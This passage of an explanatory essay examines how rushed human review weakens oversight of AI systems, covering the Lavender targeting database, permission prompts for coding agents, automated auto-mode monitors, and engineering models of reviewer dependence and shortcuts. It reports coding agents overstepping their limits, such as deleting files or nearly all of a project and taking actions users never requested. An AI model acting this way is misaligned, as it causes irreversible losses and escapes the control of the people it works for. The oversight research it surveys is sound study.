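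The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and said Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition.

Later reporting cast doubt on that denial. In *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024), Elizabeth Dwoskin reported that officers originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction by Lavender, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told her that some poorly trained colleagues had attacked people without any human intelligence to support the prediction. The military denied that its use of AI endangered civilians and said that better tools had made its intelligence more accurate.

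The two sides may partly be describing different things, one the written rule and the other what officers did. A rule can require an independent examination while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on it, just as two pilots can both fail to look at a control that their checklist requires them to check. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony and may not be typical, especially for senior targets, which reportedly received more scrutiny. Records of how long officers kept each file open and how often they rejected a name would show what usually happened, but the army has not published them.

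### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN described a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship. It is unknown whether the people who handled the report were short of time. To blame haste for the mistake, an investigator would need to know when the report was due, how long it would have taken to check the ship against other evidence, and whether anyone tried. People also pass on plausible errors when they have plenty of time to check. If the people handling the report had only the AI's summary and not the data behind it, more time would not have made the error easier to find.

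## How carefully do people check AI agents that ask for permission?

A coding agent writes and runs software for a developer, who must approve some of its actions. She can take ten minutes over a request, whereas an air defence crew has only seconds to decide. But the agent may ask hundreds of times a day, and it stops work each time until she answers. The largest datasets on how people respond come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code.

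### How an agent asks

In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before it runs most commands, though commands that only read files usually run without one. According to Anthropic's documentation, a typical prompt describes the action in a few words, such as "Run the test suite", and gives the exact command. The developer can answer "yes", "no", or "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind. Some prompts also let her switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of her.

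If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command, the software saves a rule in the project's settings and from then on approves every command that fits it, including in later sessions on the same project. How much the rule covers depends on its wording. For git, a program that stores past versions of code, the user can allow only the command that displays the history, or every git command, including those that discard work.

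A standing rule like this is a form of bundling, because it replaces the separate decisions that manual mode requires for each command with a single decision. It also gives the developer less chance to check than the supervisor at the invented water company had, since she could have read the thirty requests in her batch, while the developer is approving commands that do not exist yet.

She can also turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic advises people to do this only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot cause damage. Users are normally free to write rules and switch off prompts, so doing either is unauthorised only if an employer has forbidden it. Employers can prevent staff from switching off prompts, but an employer who relies on a written policy may never learn that someone has ignored it.

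### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post from August, reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. If 2 in every 1,000 prompts were for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 998, or 99.8 per cent. Users who reject 3 per cent refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether those 30 include the 2 harmful ones.

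The contrast with plans is better evidence, because it suggests the same users do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, but she probably has no preference about how the agent runs a test.

Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Anthropic says 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so either 48 per cent or about 24 per cent of users could have had a very broad rule. A quarter of interactive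 sessions began with the prompts switched off.

These choices affect what the 97 per cent measures. Sessions without prompts add nothing to the count, and developers who have already allowed routine commands are asked only about the rest. The figure therefore covers only the decisions that users had not made in advance or left to the agent.

Experienced users are more likely to let agents run without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users do this in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes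 wrong.

On that reading, experienced users have moved from approving to monitoring, and they have to notice trouble while they can still stop it. Noticing it in time is harder when the agent works alone for a long time. The longest 0.1 per cent of its uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The interruption rate is also a weak measure of safety, because people often interrupted to supply missing information or because the agent was slow.

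### A test with a dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with the agent on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

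Only 143 of the testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Testers who had answered more prompts were less likely to refuse a dangerous command. About 17 per cent stopped it early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Habituation, a decline in attention to a request after many repetitions, could explain the difference, as could tiredness. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

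Anthropic mentions no deadline in the test, and even the testers who saw the command early usually approved it. Most of the failures can therefore be explained without a short time limit or a long run of prompts.

### Objections to the test

The hired testers were working on an artificial project, so they had less reason to stop a dangerous command than a developer whose employer could lose its customer records. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted danger was more obvious than many real ones. Nobody has measured whether these effects outweigh the testers' weaker incentive. Even if developers working on their own code were four times as vigilant as the testers, they would still stop only 54 per cent of such commands.

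Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users did have something at stake. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

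Anthropic designed the comparison, decided what to publish, and was also justifying a product change. Its post announced that auto mode would become the default on most individual and team plans, and promoted the mode as a way to get more work done. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help to distinguish careful reading from general suspicion.

Anthropic's engineers were more cautious in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They reported that the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. They wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The later test does not contradict this, because it measured how people typically review prompts, not how well they can review them when they try.

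### Eighteen decisions about an ordinary day

In an independent experiment, people were much more willing to refuse permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

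Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60 per cent of the seven. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, about eight seconds each, and still did far better than Anthropic's testers.

The most likely reason for the difference is that problems were more common in the simulated day, when more than a third of the prompts deserved a second look. Each tester encountered only one bad command in a long run of harmless ones. The simulation also described each action in plain language and ended before anyone could answer 50 prompts. The people and tasks were different too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

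Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose whether the agent could act without asking, had to ask first or must never act. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the seven unrequested actions. Permissive rules accounted for few of the failures. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they approved 133 at a prompt and only 15 ran automatically.

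Yan did not establish why people with rules approved more at the prompt. The comparison is also imperfect because recruitment was extended late in the study for this group alone. Not every approval was a mistake, since a user may welcome an action she did not request. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to.

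In a third group, an AI model handled harmless actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46 per cent of them. This kind of automated check therefore still depends on people's decisions about the actions it refers to them.

### Checking the code afterwards

Developers can also catch problems before and after an agent asks for permission. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin supervising an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue until they have verified the result. A developer who approves commands freely may therefore be relying on her later review of the code.

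Reviewing an agent's code cannot catch everything, because a command can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the finished program. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they reviewed code and approved actions. Those who reviewed code carefully were apparently not much more careful with commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

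People may also come to check the code less carefully. Developers usually submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers each completed at least ten reviews over seven months in 2025.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
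|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first and last tenths makes the trend look strongest. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28 per cent became less so. Even at the end, fewer than half of reviews ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent for permission prompts.

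Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments. But reviewers usually comment to point out problems. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read it as closely as before would also approve more of it and comment less.

The agents probably did improve, since all four of the main ones received updates in 2025. Yu and colleagues report two findings that suggest this is not the whole explanation. Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date, although the two are hard to separate because everyone gains experience over time. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, this second finding is just as consistent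 with better agents as with less careful reading of their code. Researchers would need to know how many defects the approved code contained to distinguish between these explanations, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality.

The delays are also hard to interpret. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting time, so a reviewer who ignores a request for 13 hours and reads it for one minute looks almost the same in the data as one who starts after 12 hours and reads for an hour. The rise could reflect a growing backlog, which would be a sign of time pressure, and hurried reviewers might well approve more and write less. But reviewers may instead have left the agents' work until last. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between how long a request waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

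### What developers say about deadlines

The most direct evidence about time pressure comes from developers' own accounts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115 others. Describing work close to a deadline, one interviewee said "I need to deliver this in 3 hours" and then "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

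A deadline hours away can affect decisions that each take seconds. If an agent produces 200 prompts during a task and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes 100 minutes. A developer with a whole day could fit that in, but one with three hours left would spend more than half of that time on prompts.

The interviewee with three hours would still test the program afterwards and release it if it worked. Such a test can reveal that the program fails, but not that the agent has deleted a file somewhere else.

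For others, the problem was the number of requests. One said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool, and another said there was "no way" to go through them all. Some had stopped paying attention because the requests had become familiar.

In the survey, 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Forty-two per cent of respondents said they sometimes skipped or stopped reading the reasoning that agents display as they work, because of time, fatigue or too much information. That answer combines three causes, so it does not show how many people were short of time.

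About 77 per cent of respondents said they looked more closely when a request would let an agent change or delete something or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention if people do it. However, most of the 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is a reason to doubt that people always check risky requests more closely.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after adjustment for how much people used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

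Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and neither compared the same people with and without a deadline. The interviews establish that some developers knowingly skip checks because they are in a hurry, but not how much more often they do so under pressure.

### Damaged and deleted files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an erased drive or lost personal documents. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Among the cases of harm or attack whose outcome was known, 40 per cent involved losses that nobody could fully repair.

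Weak human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user was entitled to change that setting, but nobody changed it back after the job was done, as with the raised alarm threshold at the water company.

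In 31 reports, the permission prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt may show the name of a script but not what the script does. A developer could read the script, but that takes far longer than clicking "yes", so she is likely to skip it under a deadline.

Zhong and colleagues did not record whether any of these users were short of time. Like the accident reports on chemical plants, their sample leaves out the cases that ended well, so it cannot show how often switching off the prompts leads to harm. Careful approval would not have prevented every case. They traced 168 reports partly to errors by the AI model and 218 partly to weak protections in the software around it.

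### Two altered prompts at xAI

A developer is usually allowed to write a broad rule for her own agent, but employees at Elon Musk's company xAI twice made unapproved changes to the system prompt of Grok, a public chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that shapes all of a chatbot's replies. It is a controlled setting much like an alarm threshold, except that one change can affect every user at once.

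In May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers to unrelated questions. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke company policy and bypassed its existing review of prompt changes. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made the change.

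This is a clearer case of unauthorised change than most in aviation or industry, because the company itself said that someone had evaded an existing rule. The motive is unknown, and xAI did not name anyone or explain how the change got past the review. Neither report mentions a deadline, and the early hour is not evidence of one.

More was reported about motive in a similar case three months earlier, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for an unapproved change to the prompt. In posts quoted by Benzinga, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

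If Babuschkin was right, the employee meant well and skipped a step that might have taken a colleague a few minutes. The employee may have been trying to save time, but Babuschkin did not say so. He blamed unfamiliarity with xAI's culture, since the employee had come from OpenAI. As a manager, Babuschkin also had an interest in presenting the change as one person's error. Either the review that xAI described in May did not yet exist in February, or an employee had avoided it then too.

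## When does a shortcut defeat a safeguard, and when does it help?

The xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt without asking apparently meant to improve it, and some departures from procedure do help. Whether a shortcut is worth taking depends partly on how much protection it removes, which we can estimate with simple calculations.

### How detection falls as reviews get shorter

Suppose a reviewer's chance of finding a fault in an item depends on the number of seconds, t, that she spends on it:

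chance of detection = 1 − exp(−t/30)

The term exp(−t/30) is the chance that she has not found the fault after t seconds. With ten minutes for five items, she can spend 120 seconds on each and will find 98 per cent of the faults. With sixty items in the same ten minutes, she has 10 seconds for each and will find 28 per cent.

| Items in ten minutes | Seconds per item | Faults found | Expected faults missed, if 1 item in 20 is faulty |
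|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 98% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 60 | 86% | 0.07 |
| 20 | 30 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 30 | 20 | 49% | 0.77 |
| 60 | 10 | 28% | 2.15 |

A reviewer who gets twelve times as many items lets through about 470 times as many faults, because more faults arrive and the reviewer finds a smaller share of them.

The formula comes from search theory, which US Navy researchers developed in the Second World War to find enemy submarines. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, worked out methods for applying probability to detection. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, derives the formula from how the eye moves, resting on one spot for a quarter to half a second and then jumping to another. If each randomly aimed glance has a small chance g of catching the target, the chance that n glances all miss it is (1 − g)^n, which is close to exp(−ng). The number of glances grows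 with time, so each extra second adds less to the chance of detection than the one before.

The 30 in the formula is just an example, and a real value would depend on the item and the reviewer. Morse reports that people looking for a book on randomly arranged shelves search about 100 to 200 books a minute and roughly follow the formula. At that speed, a value of 30 seconds corresponds to finding one title among 50 to 100 books.

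Morse also compares random glances with an orderly search that never covers the same spot twice. If an orderly search takes 30 seconds to cover an item, it finds every fault in that time, while random glances find 63 per cent. After ten seconds, the orderly search finds 33 per cent and random glances find 28 per cent. Working through each item in a fixed order could therefore help a moderately hurried reviewer a lot, but it would do little for a reviewer with sixty items. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, which concerns searches of workstation displays, uses similar orderly and memory-free searches as the two extremes.

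The formula probably overestimates how many faults a hurried reviewer finds. It assumes she starts searching at once, but she may need eight seconds to open an item and see what it is. In a ten-second review, that leaves two seconds for searching, and detection falls to 6 per cent, whereas a 120-second review still finds about 98 per cent. Faults are also usually rare. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes a "low-prevalence effect", in which people often miss targets they seldom see. In breast screening, for example, only 3 to 5 cases in 1,000 are cancers. More time also won't help if the evidence is missing.

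A reviewer with sixty items and ten minutes could also check five properly and leave the rest. If the other 55 go ahead unread, she finds only about 8 per cent of all the faults, compared with 28 per cent if she glances at everything. But if each item takes eight seconds to open, she finds slightly fewer faults by glancing at everything than by checking five properly. If the other 55 can wait, checking five properly means she lets almost no faults through, but the remaining items are delayed.

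### What does a second reviewer add?

How much of this protection a second reviewer recovers depends on how independently they judge. In Anthropic's test, people missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. If two reviewers each miss 86 per cent independently, together they miss 74 per cent (0.86 × 0.86). If the second approves whatever the first approved, the pair still misses 86 per cent.

Most pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method that engineers have used since the 1980s to estimate errors in nuclear plants, has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them in one equation. Applied to two reviewers, it becomes:

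chance the second misses a fault the first missed = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently, and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1.

| Dependence | d | Both miss, if each alone misses 86% | Both miss, if each alone misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 74% | 1% |
| Low | 0.05 | 75% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 76% | 2.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 80% | 5.5% |
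| Complete | 1 | 86% | 10% |

Two good reviewers miss ten times as many faults when their judgements are completely dependent as when they work independently. Independence makes much less difference to two poor reviewers, who miss most faults either way.

The values of d are conventions. Yang and Park point out that THERP's developers gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated d for eight pairs of steps that students carried out in a simulated reactor start-up, and got values from 0.2 to 1. Each estimate depends on only one or two trials in which both steps failed. The same student performed both steps in each pair, so we can learn little from the results about how far one person relies on another.

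Two reviewers can also miss the same faults without communicating, because some faults are hard for anyone to spot. Anthropic's results suggest that people and software can share blind spots in this way. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If a command had to pass both the tester and the software, 110 of the 1,053 would have got through, compared with 116 if it had to pass only the software.

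Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medication at a children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses. For 92.5 per cent of those, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent.

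Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between these required checks and fewer errors, but they may have missed a modest benefit because only 231 of the doses had no check or an incomplete one. When a second check was optional, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower if nurses did one. That figure may overstate the benefit if careful nurses were more likely to ask for a check, or understate it if nurses asked for checks on the riskiest doses.

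Laboratory results are more encouraging. In two experiments, Cymek asked people to search images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs that inspected the same images in turn. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither made less effort than people working alone. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent less time searching. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments. All participants worked under slight time pressure, so the results do not show whether a tighter limit would make second inspectors rely more on the marks.

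In an earlier experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), two people checked an automated system at the same time. Individually, people who shared the job found 25 per cent fewer of the system's failures than people who worked alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. Each partner apparently did less because they expected the other to do the work.

### Checking a machine's work

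A person who checks a machine's output acts as a second reviewer. Suppose the machine misses 5 per cent of faults and the person, working alone, would miss 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If the person accepts everything the machine has passed, the check adds nothing and 5 per cent of faults still get through.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with the defects it had found marked in red. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five, all in the last quarter of the task. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, and students working alone found 4.2. Deference to the robot therefore roughly doubled the average number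 students missed, from 0.8 to 1.7.

The students who worked with the robot still uncovered almost all of each board and took their time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager who measured only how long they looked or how much of the board they uncovered would have missed the problem.

If the deferential students left the robot's correct marks in place, each student and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects. Students working alone found 84 per cent of the five defects that the robot missed. At that rate, a student alone would have found about 81 of the 96. Deference can therefore weaken the human check and still leave the combined system better than the person alone, provided that the machine is good. The weaker check matters more if the few defects that the machine misses are the dangerous ones.

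### How one change can remove several protections

An unauthorised change can do more damage than a hurried approval if several protections depend on the same setting. In the invented water company, suppose the pressure alarm also pages the duty engineer and updates the software that ranks repair requests. When the supervisor raises the threshold to silence the horn, she also stops the pages and the updates, so the change may be a mistake even if she is right that the horn is a nuisance.

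Suppose each of these three protections fails to reveal a dangerous pressure drop on 1 occasion in 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 1 occasion in 8,000. But if all three depend on the threshold, and it is too high for 1 per cent of the year, they fail together on about 1 occasion in 99. An engineer who multiplied the three failure rates would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of about 80.

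Safeguards on an airliner can also depend on the same condition. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes "normal law", the usual flight-control mode of an Airbus A320. In this mode, the computers keep the aircraft within safe limits of pitch and roll, and the pilot cannot stall it even by pulling the control stick fully back. A spoken low-speed warning also works only in normal law. A pilot whose action takes the aircraft out of this mode can therefore lose both the stall protection and the warning at once.

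The crew of AirAsia flight 8501, also an A320, lost several protections in this way when they cut the power to two computers, apparently to stop a nuisance warning. Staff at the Sterigenics plant similarly defeated the backup ventilation by skipping the gas washes. Both groups seem to have considered only the function they wanted to get rid of.

### When the record shows a review that did not happen

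An approval log records that someone signed or clicked, but not what that person looked at. At the children's hospital, two signatures would look the same for the 36 independent checks as for the 3,296 primed ones. A manager who counted signatures would find that nurses followed the rule more than nine times in ten. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the research, warns that a check documented as complete was not necessarily attentive and independent.

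*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, describes how such records arise. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. When staff and time were short, nurses used primed checks to meet this requirement, and the study calls these checks "performative at best". Some nurses also thought that repeated checks of a familiar medicine were pointless, and one said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

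The nurses were not necessarily lying, because the form required a second signature and they supplied one. But the record can still mislead. Suppose a reviewer approves sixty items in ten minutes, three of them faulty, and a manager who sees the log assumes she reviewed each as thoroughly as if she had only five items. The manager expects about 0.05 faults to get through, but the formula predicts 2.15. The log also makes ten minutes look like enough time for sixty items, so the manager has no reason to add staff. A blank entry would have been safer, because someone might have noticed that the item still needed a review.

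Timestamps would reveal that each review lasted ten seconds. They would not have revealed the inattention of the students who worked with the robot.

### Why some departures help

Hollnagel argues for flexibility because written procedures have limits. Nobody can foresee every combination of events, and the time, staff and equipment available rarely match the conditions a procedure was written for. People therefore adjust what they do, and he argues that these adjustments keep systems working on most days.

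US Airways flight 1549 is a well-documented example. On 15 January 2009, about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia in New York, the A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew had about three and a half minutes before they reached the water.

According to the NTSB, the most suitable checklist was the one for failure of both engines. It was three pages long, and Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have much more time. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to recover. The crew completed about a third of the checklist and never reached the part on landing in water.

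About ten seconds after the strike, before he called for the checklist, the captain said "I'm starting the APU", meaning the auxiliary power unit, which drives a generator that can replace the ones on the engines. The crew would not have reached this step in time if they had followed the checklist in its printed order. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit early secured the electrical supply and kept the aircraft in normal law, which protects against a stall. All 155 people on board survived.

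The captain changed the order of the procedure without abandoning it. The first officer worked through the checklist while the captain flew the aircraft and talked to controllers. US rules allow such a change in an emergency, so it was authorised.

Crews who have to improvise usually seem to struggle, which would make flight 1549 unusual. The NTSB cites a 2005 NASA report on emergencies that pilots had described in voluntary reports. Crews successfully handled more than 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist), but only about 7 per cent of the others. Emergencies without a good checklist may be harder, so the gap does not measure the value of checklists alone.

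### What separates helpful from harmful departures?

A shortcut is more likely to help if the operator knows what the safeguard is for, finds out quickly whether the shortcut is working, can reverse it and tells others about it. The table applies these tests to several cases, including the clipped messages that Frankfurt's air traffic controllers use to save time.

| Departure | Knew the purpose? | Quick feedback? | Reversible? | Disclosed? |
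|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early power unit start, flight 1549 | Probably | Yes, from cockpit displays | Yes | Yes, aloud |
| Clipped messages, Frankfurt | Yes | Yes, when the pilot reads the message back | Yes, by repeating it | Yes, on a shared frequency |
| Circuit breakers, AirAsia 8501 | Apparently not | Yes, but nobody corrected the roll for nine seconds | Not once the aircraft had stalled | Unclear |
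| Skipped washes, Sterigenics | No | Not before the explosion | No | Yes, to a supervisor |
| Emergency hose, Illiopolis | Probably not for that reactor | Too late to stop the release | No | No |

The purpose of a safeguard can be hard to identify. The nurse who said that Wednesday's dose was still right had a reasonable argument against checking the prescription again. But a second check can also catch a mistake in preparing today's dose, such as the wrong amount in a syringe, and Wednesday's check doesn't show whether today's dose was prepared correctly.

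Feedback is useful only if it arrives while the operator can still act on it. If a Frankfurt pilot mishears a clipped message and reads it back wrongly, the controller can correct the mistake within seconds. The technicians at Sterigenics received no sign that gas remained in the chamber until the explosion.

A reversible change can become permanent if nobody reverses it, as with the water supervisor's alarm threshold if she forgets to restore it. Telling someone else about a change gives them a chance to object or undo it. But disclosure is not enough by itself. At Sterigenics, the supervisor who approved the change shared the technicians' misunderstanding.

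An operator under time pressure may not be able to meet every test. If she has ten seconds, she may have to act before she can ask anyone, so she needs to understand the safeguard already. A developer who switches off an agent's permission prompts to meet a deadline three hours away has time to tell a colleague and write down when to switch them back on.

These four tests are a way to reason about cases, but they have not been proven to predict accidents. The answers in the table come from accounts written after the outcomes were known, which makes it easy to credit the successful captain with understanding and deny it to the others.

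### Why the outcome is a poor guide

The NTSB found that flight 1549's landing succeeded mostly because of fortunate circumstances. Visibility was good, the water was calm and the crew were very experienced. The aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, which the rules did not require for this trip, and rescue vessels were close by. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, said the flight could have ended in tragedy if "even a single element had changed", according to Medill, a news site run by Northwestern University's journalism school.

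The good outcome can also hide errors. The captain believed he had kept the aircraft at a safe speed, but the flight recorder showed that it flew the last 200 feet of the descent at 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed. It hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate Airbus had assumed for such a landing, and the impact damaged the rear of the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and excessive workload.

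It is fairer to judge the captain's early start of the power unit by what he knew at the time. He had just seen both engines lose power, and they normally supplied the aircraft's electricity. Starting the unit took a moment and ruled out no other option, so it would have been a good decision even if the aircraft had broken up on the river.

Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look wrong. In simulations after the accident, pilots could reach a runway only by turning towards it immediately after the bird strike, before a real crew could have understood what had happened. In the one simulated flight that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do, the pilot tried to return to LaGuardia and failed.

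## What makes these shortcuts rarer or less harmful?

An organisation can reduce time pressure by adding reviewers, extending deadlines or sending people fewer decisions. It can also try to improve each check without changing the workload, for example through training or a different screen design. Most experiments on deference have tested the second approach, with uneven results.

### Getting people to check a machine's advice

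In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused the simulated flying task with an imperfect aid. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, or one part of it, afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable only for their response times or their tracking did not benefit in the same way. A manager who holds reviewers to account only for speed should therefore not expect them to catch more errors.

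Accountability may help professionals less. It made no significant difference to the airline pilots in the false-fire experiment, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for what they do. Accountability gives people a reason to check but no extra time, and neither experiment tested its effect under a shorter deadline.

Operators may check an aid's advice more thoroughly if they have seen it fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them learned that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not every reading. Too few students followed a false diagnosis to show whether the training prevented commission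 errors. Checking more readings also takes time at every later fault, so an overloaded operator might know she should check and still be unable to.

Teaching people about automation bias seems to reduce commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice, but not omission errors, in which they miss an event because the aid didn't flag it. Skitka and colleagues found this pattern in a study of student crews published in 2000. A likely reason is that a trained person can question wrong advice when it appears on the screen, but has no prompt to look for an event the aid has missed.

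A recent trial suggests that general training in AI does not reliably stop people from following wrong AI recommendations. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those with sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

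Adding a second person is expensive, and it did not reduce automation-related errors among professional pilots in a simulator (*Aircrews and automation bias*, Mosier and colleagues, 2001). Student crews also did no better than students working alone. Both crew members see the same warning at the same moment, so they don't judge it independently. A second person who works from different evidence might help more, but these experiments did not test that.

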